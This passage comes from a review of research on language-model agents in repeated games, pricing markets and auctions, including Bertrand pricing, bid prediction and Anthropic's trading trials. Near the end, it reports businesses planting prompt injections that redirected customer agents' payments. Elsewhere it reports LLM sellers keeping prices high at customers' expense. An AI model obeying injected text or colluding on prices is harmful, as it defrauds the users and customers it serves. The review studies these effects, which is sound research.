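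One result appears to conflict with this. When the opponent's type was hardest to infer, because the prompt gave only two possible payoff tables, Llama chose the best response to the true type 94 percent of the time, and Qwen3 did so 86 percent of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have reacted directly to the history without working out the type. The rates may also be high because the opponents in this condition seem to have played equilibrium strategies. If such a strategy is mixed, both of the model's actions have the same expected payoff, so either is a best response. If it is pure, the opponent makes the same move every time and is easy to predict.

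The gap between what a model believes and how it plays is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026), the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

### Whether the two papers conflict

These measurements don't refute the theorem, which describes what agents with certain abilities eventually do. The experiment tests whether particular models have those abilities. The simulations don't conflict with the experiment either. Kang's successful agents used software to compare payoffs, the step at which Sobotka and colleagues found the models weakest. The opponents also differed, and two copies of Qwen that settle into a steady pattern are much easier to respond to than an opponent that keeps playing A 60 percent of the time.

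The papers disagree about how to describe an unaided language model. Kang concludes that stability can come from the "intrinsic reasoning and learning properties" of modern agents. The evidence for this is weak because Kang's own model followed the cooperative plans reliably only with the extra software, and the updates that Sobotka and colleagues measured drifted away from Bayes' rule within ten rounds. But Sobotka and colleagues asked for a one-letter answer, and a model that reasons at length before answering may do better. Measuring beliefs and actions during Kang's 200-round games, with reasoning switched on and no added software, would resolve more of the disagreement than either paper can alone.

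### Matching a partner's choice

In a pure coordination game, the best response is to choose whatever the partner will probably choose, so acting on a belief takes little calculation. This may be why fictitious play did well in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, where linked pairs of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents tried to pick the same letter out of ten. The prompt also helped, because it asked each agent to work out from its history which letter was most likely to succeed.

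The agents remembered their last two, five or ten interactions. Fictitious play's lead over reinforcement learning in likelihood was largest with a memory of two. If an agent chose M and then P while its partners chose Y and then J, fictitious play assigns 25 points each to Y and J and −50 to every other letter, so it makes a fairly specific prediction that the agent will choose Y or J. Under reinforcement learning, the agent has learned only that M and P failed.

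After two players succeed by choosing the same letter, fictitious play, reinforcement learning and inertia all tend to predict that they will choose it again. Over the last 50 rounds, the average success rate was between 85 and 99.6 percent for every combination of memory length and network type. The models' predictions therefore differ mostly in the early rounds and in rounds between agents whose neighbourhoods had settled on different letters.

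Memory also affected how well the group coordinated, as fictitious play would suggest. If an agent's partners all switch from A to B, fictitious play favours B after two rounds with a memory of two, but only after six with a memory of ten. In networks with short paths between agents, success in the final rounds fell from 99.6 percent with the shortest memory to 85.2 percent with the longest. In more clustered networks it fell only from 94.2 to 89.1 percent, but those groups more often ended up using several letters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents linking different parts of a network did worst, and attribute this to conflicting signals from their neighbours, which a longer memory preserves.

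Two other models usually made the same choices as Gemini. Given 240 of Gemini's histories from rounds 100 to 200, Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) chose the same letter as Gemini 95.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4o mini (2024) 94.2 percent. These figures measure agreement only on the next move after a Gemini history. Groups made up of the other models could still develop differently, since even a few different choices early on might establish another letter.

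### Six players and a shared target

With more players, an agent has to form beliefs about a whole group, and it can't punish one defector without hurting everyone else. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone sees all the contributions. If the pool reaches 120, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

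An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. A player who contributes this much is certain to keep the remaining 20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody contributes, each player expects 40(1 − p). These payoffs are equal at a risk of p = 0.5, so the group does better by contributing nothing when the risk is lower and by contributing exactly the target when it is higher. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, because no player can reach the target alone.

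The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), Qwen3-235B (2025), and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20 (all 2026). When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five contributed roughly the equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero. Generosity can't explain contributions at zero risk, because the pool returns nothing and there is no catastrophe to prevent.

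The prompt may explain some of this behaviour. It described the pool as a climate account, stated that the group must reach the target and included two hints at an equal split, but it didn't specify the player's goal. More neutral wording made little difference. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing the equal share at high risk. Predicting a best response therefore also requires an assumption about the agent's goal, and one sentence in the prompt could change that goal for these models.

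Goals don't fully explain the models' behaviour, though. In separate calls, the researchers asked the models which of two plans would earn a player more on average. In one, the player paid 2 units each round and the group met the target. In the other, the player paid nothing and the group fell short. Several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amount. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and action in mostly newer models.

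Self-play can't show whether an agent is responding to its partners, because six copies of a fixed rule behave the same way as six players who each expect the others to contribute their share. Huynh and colleagues therefore also placed each model with five programs that followed simple rules. Suppose all five contribute 2 per round and the risk is 30 percent. The model does best by contributing nothing, which gives it an expected 0.7 × 40 = 28 units, compared with 20 if it also contributes 2 per round. If the programs never contribute, the target is out of reach and anything the model contributes is wasted. No model consistently made the best response. Every model still contributed something when the programs never did, and two continued even after the outcome was certain.

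For agents like these, inertia should predict most individual contributions well, but it can miss the one that decides whether the group succeeds. When Huynh and colleagues mixed two models in a group, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused a group whose other members paid exactly their equal share to miss the target. If that agent had paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, inertia, which can't predict the first round, would be right about the next eight and wrong about the last.

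## Language models setting prices in a two-seller market

Unlike cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation between two sellers that learn to keep their prices high harms their customers, so competition authorities have a direct interest in how such agents play. One recent pricing experiment also tests a simple model of an LLM agent, both by predicting the agent's next move and by running the model on its own output to see whether it reproduces the agent's behaviour. The experiment includes the inertia baseline that was missing from the inspection game.

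### Why one round of competition leads to low prices

In Bertrand competition, sellers set prices at the same time and customers then choose between them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses a version with two sellers of the same product. Each unit costs a seller 0.10. Customers buy 1,000 units per period from the cheaper seller if its price is at most 0.36, and the sellers split the sales if their prices are equal. Sellers choose from 21 prices, from 0.10 to 0.36 in steps of 0.013.

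If both sellers charge 0.36, each earns 0.26 × 500 = 130. A seller that cuts its price by one step gets all the customers and earns 0.247 × 1,000 = 247. The other seller then has the same reason to cut. When both are k steps above cost, the choice for each is between

Matching: k · 0.013 · 500

Undercutting by one step: (k − 1) · 0.013 · 1,000

Undercutting earns a seller more whenever the shared price is more than two steps above cost. The only equilibria in which both sellers charge the same fixed price are therefore at cost (0.100), one step above it (0.113) and two steps above it (0.126).

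In a second version, the products differ slightly, so a seller with a higher price keeps some customers. The cost is 1, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the sellers' combined profit is highest at about 1.93. Researchers often report prices in this market as an index:

Δ = (p − 1.47) / (1.93 − 1.47)

The index is 0 at the one-round equilibrium price and 1 at the price a single owner of both firms would choose. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can sustain many outcomes in either market, including high prices.

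### Q-learners and GPT-4 as sellers

In the best-known experiment, published in 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put Q-learning programs in the market with differing products, and the programs learned to charge more than the equilibrium price. When a rival cut its price, a program lowered its own and then gradually returned to the old level, a pattern that resembled punishment and reward. But the programs needed around 1.5 million rounds to learn this, as Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, and few sellers could experiment for that long.

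An LLM agent needs no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received its cost, the prices, sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. The researchers prompted it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or the possibility that the rival was also a program.

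Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs for each. One included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the other included a note that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended above the equilibrium level under both prompts, but they were clearly higher under the first, where the sellers' combined profits came close to the maximum. Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

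The researchers searched the model's notes for a reason for the high prices. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences contained the phrase "price war" or "pricing war", but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they reset a game to an early round, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let play continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. This shows that the notes influence the price, which earlier researchers could not establish from an agent's moves alone. Because the phrase was so rare in the original notes, the test doesn't show that worries about price wars explain most of the high prices.

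The pricing looked somewhat like tit-for-tat. On average, a seller lowered or raised its price after its rival did the same, and the response faded over several rounds.

### The same model with two interfaces

A deployment interface is what an agent is shown, what it remembers, what form its output takes and how often it acts. Bichler and colleagues kept the language model the same, Google's Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), and changed the interface. These are the two main versions:

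| | Single-price interface | Distribution interface |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One price | A probability for each of the 21 prices |
| Decision | Every period | Every 25 periods |
| History | Last 100 periods, one entry each | Last 75 periods, summarised by price |
| Rival's past prices | Shown | Hidden in the main tests |
| Goal in the prompt | Maximise long-run profit | Choose prices that perform well |
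| Memory | Its own notes | Its own notes and previous distribution |

The first is close to the set-up of Fish and colleagues. The second needs far fewer calls to the model, so it is cheaper to run. Between decisions, the software draws each period's price from the model's latest distribution.

The two interfaces led to nearly opposite results in self-play with identical products. With the single-price interface, the lower of the two prices averaged 0.322 late in the game over five runs of 300 periods, and customers kept 15 percent of the total gains from trade. With the distribution interface, it averaged 0.113 over ten runs of 2,000 periods, and customers kept 95 percent of the gains.

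The low prices are partly a result of selection. Bichler and colleagues had picked the distribution interface from a set of candidates using several criteria, including how close each came to equilibrium when playing itself. But a second version that decided every 50 periods also ended at 0.113, even though they had chosen it for high profits and prices after removing the candidates with the worst learning scores. Its prompt had the same profit goal as the single-price interface, so the difference in goals can't be the main explanation for the low prices.

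### Information mattered more than output format

To find out which part of the interface was responsible, the researchers started from the single-price version and changed its parts separately and together. They ran each version five times in the market with differing products. The table gives the price index over the last 100 periods.

| Change to the single-price interface | Price index |
|---|---|
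| None | 0.97 |
| Choose from a list of 21 prices | 1.09 |
| Give probabilities for the 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Hide the rival's price | 0.56 |
| Summarise the history | 0.53 |
| Summarise the history and hide the rival's price | 0.31 |
| Both of these, with probabilities as output | 0.24 |
| All of these, deciding every 50 periods | 0.14 |

Changing only the output format left prices as high as before. The values above 1 partly reflect a different scaling for the 21-price list. Changing the information roughly halved the index. The evidence is stronger for the summary than for hiding the rival's price, because all five runs with a summary fell below the range of the unchanged version, while the runs with a hidden price varied from about 0.25 to 0.93.

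The amount of history does not seem to matter, since a model that saw only the last five periods, one by one, had an index of 1.13. The summary probably makes a difference because it has one row for each price, with average sales and profits, and so loses most of the order of events. An agent can no longer easily see that its rival cut prices just after it did. The model's notes also referred to the rival less often. Wording about the rival, such as its reactions or a price war, appeared in 3 to 6 percent of notes with a summary and hidden prices, compared with 96 to 99 percent with the full history and the rival's prices.

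When sellers use different interfaces, prices can stay above the equilibrium range even if one seller cannot see the other's prices. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent using the single-price interface with one that used a version of the distribution interface and made a decision every period. When both could see their rival's prices, prices settled near the ceiling of 0.36. When only the single-price agent could, it repeatedly raised its price to the ceiling and later cut it to win back customers, while the other agent followed at a lower price. The lower of the two prices averaged 0.26, still well above the equilibrium range. The agent that could not see its rival's prices earned 71 percent of the profit in the last 100 periods. Each result comes from a single run.

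### Profits against other learning programs

A firm deciding whether to pay for a language model would want to know how it does against the pricing software that competitors already use. The researchers therefore ran the distribution interface against four standard learning algorithms for 2,000 periods, ten times each:

- **Exp3** makes prices that have earned well more likely and keeps experimenting.
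- **BM-RM** combines several learners of that kind, one for each price.
- **UCB** picks the price with the best average profit so far, plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried.
- **PPO** is a reinforcement-learning method that optimises total reward over batches of recent play.

The language model earned between 71 and 72 percent of the total profit against each of them, mainly by undercutting. In the last 200 periods, it charged less than its opponent 57 to 60 percent of the time.

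Much of this advantage comes from the opponents' slow learning. In a separate test with settings meant to help them converge, markets made up only of such programs took a median of about 640,000 periods to settle at competitive prices. Two of the opponents also kept experimenting at the same rate throughout the 2,000-period games. Exp3 chose prices at random in 30 percent of periods and BM-RM in 50 percent, so they often set high prices that a rival could undercut.

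The single-price interface did worse against opponents that used more information. Bichler and colleagues call a program a full-information learner if it can use its rival's price and the way customers choose to calculate what each of the 21 prices would have earned in that period. One such learner, coin betting, undercut the language model's high prices by one or two steps and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped charging high prices, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. A version of fictitious play that gives recent rounds more weight took 54 percent of the profit over 100 periods.

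Against a third full-information learner, the language model took 75 percent of the profit, but prices were mostly so close to cost that the total was small. These were single runs. The researchers did not test the distribution interface against full-information learners, so its share of 71 to 72 percent may hold only against slow opponents.

### A model of the distribution interface

Bichler and colleagues then tried to reproduce the agent's behaviour with a simple rule. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, search the agent's decisions and notes for recurring patterns. They built the rule with a part for each pattern and call it downward-biased belief search.

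Number the prices from k = 0 (cost) to k = 20 (the ceiling). Let r be the profit earned in a period, divided by the most that one seller could earn, and let y be 1 if a price above cost sold nothing and 0 otherwise. After each period, the surrogate updates two numbers for the price it charged:

v(k) ← λr + (1 − λ)v(k)

φ(k) ← λy + (1 − λ)φ(k)

The first update is the reinforcement-learning baseline, with λ as the learning rate. The second keeps a record of failures. Every 25 periods, the surrogate gives each price a score:

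S(k) = v(k) − β₁φ(k) − β₂ · max(k − m, 0)

Here m is the price it charged most often in the last 25 periods, so the final term penalises prices above that level. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the surrogate moves a small part of the probability to the prices just above m as an experiment. The result is the search distribution. Inertia comes in at the last step:

Next distribution = w · (recent prices) + (1 − w) · (search distribution)

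"Recent prices" stands for how often the agent has charged each price lately, with more weight on the latest periods.

The fitted inertia weight w was between 0.55 and 0.60, so more than half of each new distribution comes from repeating old prices. The learning rate was 0.82, so the latest result at a price largely replaces earlier ones. The penalty β₂ was 0.096 per step, but raising the price by one step can add at most 0.05 to r, because 20 steps cover the whole range of profit from 0 to 1. A price above m therefore scores lower than m even if both have just sold to every customer.

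The failure weight β₁ was only 0.018, although the agent mentioned failed prices or a lack of sales in 90 percent of its notes. A price that sells nothing earns nothing, which already lowers v, so a separate record of failures adds little.

The rule does not model the opponent, which affects the surrogate only by changing the surrogate's profits. In the terms used for the earlier games, the rule is reinforcement learning with strong inertia and a reluctance to raise prices.

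### Two tests with different winners

The test data came from seven kinds of game with identical products: self-play and games against each of the four standard learners, a second version of UCB, and a seller that always priced at cost. There were ten games of each kind. The researchers fitted one set of parameters to all seven kinds, leaving out one game of each kind at a time for testing.

In the one-step test, each model predicted the agent's next price distribution. The error is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one, as a percentage of the price range (one price step is 5 percent). In the free-running test, the error is the difference between the model's average price and the agent's over the last 500 periods, when each played against the same opponent.

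| Model | One-step error, all blocks | Blocks where the mean price moved | Other blocks | Free-running price error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with inertia | 4.9 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.020 |
| Search rule alone | 6.0 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 0.030 |
| Persistence (inertia alone) | 4.9 | 12.1 | 3.1 | 0.074 |
| Up after a sale, down after none | 7.1 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 0.063 |
| Fictitious play | 15.6 | 18.1 | 15.6 | 0.042 |
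| Undercut the rival's last price | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.5 | 0.033 |
| Agent's average in the other games | 10.8 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 0.013 |

Persistence had the lowest overall error in one-step prediction, though the full surrogate's error was the same after rounding. This is unsurprising, since the agent's mean price moved by less than one price step in 78 percent of blocks. Predicting the agent's exact last distribution again might have done better, because the persistence model only roughly estimates that distribution from 25 prices drawn from it. Bichler and colleagues do not report the error for that prediction.

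In the other 22 percent of blocks, where the mean price moved by at least one step, the search rule alone was the most accurate. It beat persistence in all seven kinds of game, but its error was still about two price steps, less than half a step better than persistence. It was also worse than persistence in the blocks where little changed.

Much of the ranking reversed in free running, where the models no longer receive the agent's real moves. Persistence went from first to last, with an error of nearly six price steps. It only repeats its own recent prices, so nothing draws it towards prices that sell, and it can't follow the agent to a new level. The rule that undercuts the rival's last price was the worst one-step predictor, because the agent spreads its probability quite differently, but in free running it came closer to the agent's final price than the other competing models did. It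 tracks the rival's price, which largely determines how much the agent can charge.

The surrogate had the smallest free-running error of any model that describes how the agent chooses. Its error was 0.020, or about one and a half price steps, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives. Predicting the agent's average distribution from the other games against the same opponent gave a smaller error, 0.013, but that method takes the outcome as its input, so it cannot predict play against an unfamiliar opponent.

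Inertia made the surrogate much more accurate here, although persistence alone performed very badly. Without inertia, the surrogate set prices about 0.04 too low and undercut the standard learners in 81 percent of late periods, compared with 59 percent for the agent. The search rule moves quickly to whichever price has just earned a good profit, and the inertia term slows that movement.

Bichler and colleagues added the inertia term after seeing this bias in the free-running results, so a new set of games would be a fairer test. They estimated the term's weight only from one-step predictions in the games used for fitting, not from those results. Each test game was also against a kind of opponent that appeared in the fitting data, and the surrogate's opening distribution came from games against that same opponent.

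### The agent the surrogate leaves out

The surrogate describes only the distribution interface. Bichler and colleagues say it does not explain how the single-price agent holds a high price or returns to one, which seems to depend on expectations about the rival. They did not fit a simple model to that agent, but some of their reported figures show how well inertia would predict its prices.

Against Exp3, the single-price agent changed its price in 30 percent of the first 150 periods and in 4 percent of the rest, so inertia would have been right about 70 percent of the time at first and 96 percent later. Against coin betting, the same agent changed its price in 81 percent of the first 150 periods, so inertia would have been right only 19 percent of the time.

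The agent's behaviour also depends on the information it receives. In the market with differing products, the single-price agent repeated its price in 92 percent of its last 50 decisions in self-play, but in only 55 percent when it received a summarised history and could not see rival prices. A rule that predicts this agent well with one interface or opponent can therefore fail with another, even with the same language model.

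Best response predicts poorly when the agent holds a high price. In the run where both sellers could see each other's prices and settled near the ceiling, the single-price agent charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival was at the ceiling or one step below, so the price with the highest immediate profit was always slightly below 0.36. Inertia would have predicted the agent's price correctly in all 100 periods, while best response would have been wrong each time.

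### Whether sellers would choose strategies that keep prices high

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which agents met. A firm would instead choose the agent that earned the most against whatever its competitors were using, and that choice might eliminate the strategies that support high prices. Luo and colleagues tested this by treating the choice of strategy as a game of its own, which they call a meta-game:

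1. They generated a pool of pricing policies in advance with Q-learning, UCB and language models.
2. They sorted the policies by how well each cooperated with its training partner and how well it did against an opponent that best responds to it.
3. They combined each type of policy with a rule for adapting during play. They call the combination a meta-strategy.
4. They simulated the meta-strategies against each other for a limited number of rounds, put the payoffs in a table and looked for Nash equilibria.

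Step 2 required both measures because an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player look equally cooperative in training, but an opponent can profitably exploit only the unconditional cooperator.

When both sellers had the same costs, each of the three kinds of algorithm had at least one equilibrium with prices above the competitive level. Firms that choose their strategies rationally could therefore end up with high prices. But these equilibria hold only among the meta-strategies in the table, and a more effective exploiter outside the table could break them. There may also be other equilibria with low prices.

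Among Q-learning strategies, high prices were less common when the sellers had fewer rounds to play or started with pessimistic estimates of future profit, and much less common when the sellers had different costs. Earlier experiments had found that high prices persisted despite different costs, but those experiments gave both sellers the same algorithm and settings instead of letting each seller choose its own.

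UCB produced higher prices than Q-learning overall, consistent with Bichler and colleagues' finding that two copies of UCB stayed near the price ceiling. Luo and colleagues add that this cooperation is easy to exploit. A Q-learning strategy that starts from random values was a best response to most of the UCB strategies, so a firm would have little reason to keep using UCB once its competitor learned this.

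The history that the language models received before the game affected their pricing. Agents that had played more cooperatively in that history tended to keep prices high, and often returned to high prices even after a rival had taken advantage of them.

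## How laboratory games differ from deployed multi-agent systems

In the games described so far, the researchers set the payoffs, so they knew what each move would earn. To predict a bidder in a real advertising auction, a researcher has to infer both what the bidder wants and how it learns. Economists have done this with data from Bing. Others have measured how petrol prices changed after stations began using pricing software. Trials of language models in markets are newer and have mostly measured outcomes without fitting a behavioural rule.

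### Inferring what an advertiser wants

When someone searches the web, the search engine auctions the ad slots on the results page. It ranks advertisers by their bid per click multiplied by a score. An advertiser pays only if someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The same advertisers compete many times a day, so this is a repeated game. But only the advertiser knows what a click is worth to it.

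Economists used to estimate that value by assuming that bidders were in a Nash equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, made a weaker assumption, which is that bidders learn well enough to have little regret. Regret here is a number:

Regret = (average profit from the best fixed bid) − (average profit from the actual bids)

Many learning algorithms push this number towards zero over time, whatever the opponents do. Economists call them no-regret learners.

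Suppose a low bid brings 10 clicks an hour at $0.40 each, a high bid brings 20 clicks at $1.00 each, and an advertiser uses each bid half the time. If a click is worth $2 to the advertiser, the low bid earns $16 an hour and the high bid $20. The advertiser averages $18, so its regret for not always bidding high is $2 an hour. If a click is worth $1.60, both bids earn $12 and the regret is zero. The method would therefore estimate the value at $1.60, where regret is lowest.

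Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to nine advertising accounts from one industry over a week. Bids changed up to several times an hour, which suggests that software was setting them. For almost 30 percent of the listings in an account, the bids had practically no regret under some assumed value of a click. For the others, even under the most favourable value, the bids earned less than the best fixed bid would have. The shortfall was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 percent of the best fixed bid's earnings. Nekipelov and colleagues think the bidders were still learning in those cases. Bids averaged about 60 percent of the estimated value of a click.

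Nobody could check these estimates against the advertisers' true values, and the method selects the value that best fits its assumption. Low regret also doesn't determine the next bid, because many different sequences of bids can have the same regret.

### Predicting the next bid

To predict bids, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, added rules for how a bidder changes its bid after each hour. They used two weeks of Bing data on thousands of advertisers bidding on 13 popular keywords. For each auction, they also had estimates of the clicks and costs that the advertiser would have had at other bids, from a tenth of its actual bid to five times as much. The expected profit from bid b in hour t is

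u(t, b) = [v − p(t, b)] · x(t, b)

where v is the estimated value of a click, p is the cost per click and x is the probability of getting one. The best-response rule chooses the bid that would have maximised this profit in the previous hour. The gradient rule moves only part of the way:

b(t+1) = b(t) + η · (slope of u(t, b) at the current bid)

The gradient rule raises the bid if a slightly higher bid would have earned more in the last hour, and η sets how far. When η = 0, the rule is the same as the inertia baseline. A third rule, "cautious best response" in the table below, chooses the bid that would have maximised last hour's profit minus a penalty for moving away from the last bid.

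Noti and Syrgkanis compared these economic rules with four statistical forecasting methods that used only past bids, except that Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook, also used the date and hour. In the one-step test, each method had access to the true bids before the hour it predicted. In the series test, each method forecast the whole test period without access to any of that period's bids. The economic rules still received the market's click and cost data hour by hour, so the series test is close to free-running reproduction but keeps the real market conditions.

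Both tests had two conditions. In one, the test period was the last tenth of each advertiser's record. In the other, the methods were fitted to night bids and used to predict day bids, on 762 days when an advertiser's day bids were clearly higher than their night bids. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual bid, with outliers removed.

| Predictor | One step, last tenth | Series, last tenth | One step, night to day | Series, night to day |
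|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient rule | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 16.5 |
| Cautious best response | – | 11.8 | – | 17.3 |
| Best response | – | 27.4 | – | 19.7 |
| Regression on the last two bids | 8.0 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 22.1 |
| Random forest | 8.5 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| Neural network | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 22.6 |
| Prophet | 10.1 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 19.1 |

Under ordinary conditions, best response was the worst predictor by a wide margin. Adding a form of inertia, a penalty for moving away from the last bid, cut its error by more than half. Responding to the whole record of past hours, much as fictitious play does, helped far less and left an error of 23.8 percent.

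When conditions shifted from night to day, the gradient rule forecast bids best. Forecasts based on past bids mostly stayed near the night-time level. Night bids averaged about 85 percent of an advertiser's overall average and day bids about 115 percent, so a forecast fixed at the night average would have been roughly 26 percent too low for daytime.

Part of the gradient rule's advantage came from the day's market data, which the bid-only methods did not receive. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network similar data, its error fell to just above the gradient rule's. In the one-step test after the shift, the gradient rule's lead over the neural network and the regression was not statistically significant.

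The study has no baseline that repeats the last bid. The gradient rule starts from that bid, so inertia could account for much of its one-step accuracy. Noti and Syrgkanis also left out advertisers whose bids never varied in the fitting or test period, and inertia would predict those bids perfectly. The change from night to day happens daily, so it is a milder test than a new auction rule or competitor would be.

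### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Outsiders often can't tell whether a person or a program set a price, even when they can see every price. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer this for petrol stations in Germany, where advanced pricing software became widely available in 2017. They used every station's prices from 2016 to 2018 to look for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. If at least two of these changed within four weeks, they counted the station as having adopted the software. About 30 percent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

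Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their prices. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would, since brands often help their stations with new technology. They then compared margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price).

Margins did not change significantly at stations that adopted the software but had no competitor in their postcode area. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 percent, if both did. An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues put this increase at 28 percent, so its size is less certain than the overall pattern. The abstract of the published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), reports that margins in areas with two or three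 stations rose only if every station adopted the software.

The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles tit-for-tat only for price cuts, whereas the GPT-4 sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment followed their rivals both up and down. Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable. The delay would fit this explanation, since Q-learning programs in simulated markets also learn slowly. But the researchers never observed the software, so they can't tell from the prices whether it learned this behaviour or managers adjusted its settings during the year.

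A model fitted to one station's prices while its rival still set prices by hand would probably have become less accurate once the rival adopted the software too, even if the first station's program stayed the same.

### Shopping agents in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft. The customers, businesses and prices were all synthetic, and no real money changed hands. In the larger version, 100 customer agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor among 300 businesses. They could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay. The payoff to a customer was

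U = V · F − P

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the items requested. If those items cost $20 on average, a suitable purchase at $18 is worth 40 − 18 = $22 to the customer. The same purchase from a restaurant without the parking that the customer asked for is worth −$18.

When the search tool showed only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) came close to the highest possible total payoff. With a more realistic search tool, longer lists of results made the agents do worse. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the total payoff by 4 percent for GPT-4o (2024), 44 percent for GPT-5 (August 2025, with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many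 they saw.

The agents' most regular behaviour was accepting the first proposal they received, which they did in 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. A rule that always picks the first proposal would therefore predict these choices quite well, but it is not one of the three standard predictors because it depends on the order in which offers arrive.

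Bansal and colleagues describe the agents' habit of accepting the first proposal as a severe bias. In a related test of whether an agent's choice depended on the order of its search results, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were identical too, accepting the first one was a best response. The habit is more worrying when offers differ. Bansal and colleagues suggest that it explains part of the harm from longer lists, since contacting more unsuitable businesses makes a poor early offer more likely.

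They also had some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. The strongest were prompt injections, passages written to look like instructions to the customer agent. These often redirected every payment to the dishonest business when the customer agent was GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B (August 2025) or Qwen3-4B (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was almost unaffected.

The agents did not learn from earlier purchases, so the experiment can't test a learning model. It is also a poor test of inertia, because a customer agent has no earlier purchase to repeat.

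### Trials with real goods and money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. In December 2025, a Claude model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat system without asking the employees for approval. Four versions of the market ran at the same time, but the employees carried out the deals from only one. In that version, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) represented everyone, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

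In two of the other versions, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), a smaller model. When the same item sold through Opus in one version and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a considerable difference given that the median price across all versions was $12. Employees represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Both comparisons come from versions in which nobody had to hand over the goods.

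Some employees had told their agents to bargain aggressively. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, or on its price after Anthropic adjusted for those employees' higher asking prices. In Pal and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a single sentence about maximising points made three models defect almost constantly. Those models could follow the sentence by always choosing the same one of two moves, whereas an agent told to bargain hard still has to choose among many prices and ways to word its offers. The market was also small, so Anthropic could have missed a modest effect.

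In a longer trial, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent set prices and looked for suppliers, and employees talked it into selling some goods at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent for the job.

For the second phase, the company replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later with Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent better search tools, customer records, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It also added a second agent as a manager. Weeks with a loss became rare.

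After the manager agent arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Counting only discounts and giveaways could therefore have given the false impression that the shop had learned to protect its profits. The manager also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks the manager did little to help, and gives more credit to a requirement that the shop agent check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

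The model, tools, prompts and customers all changed over the same months, so the profits can't show how much each change contributed.

### Eight versions of the same history

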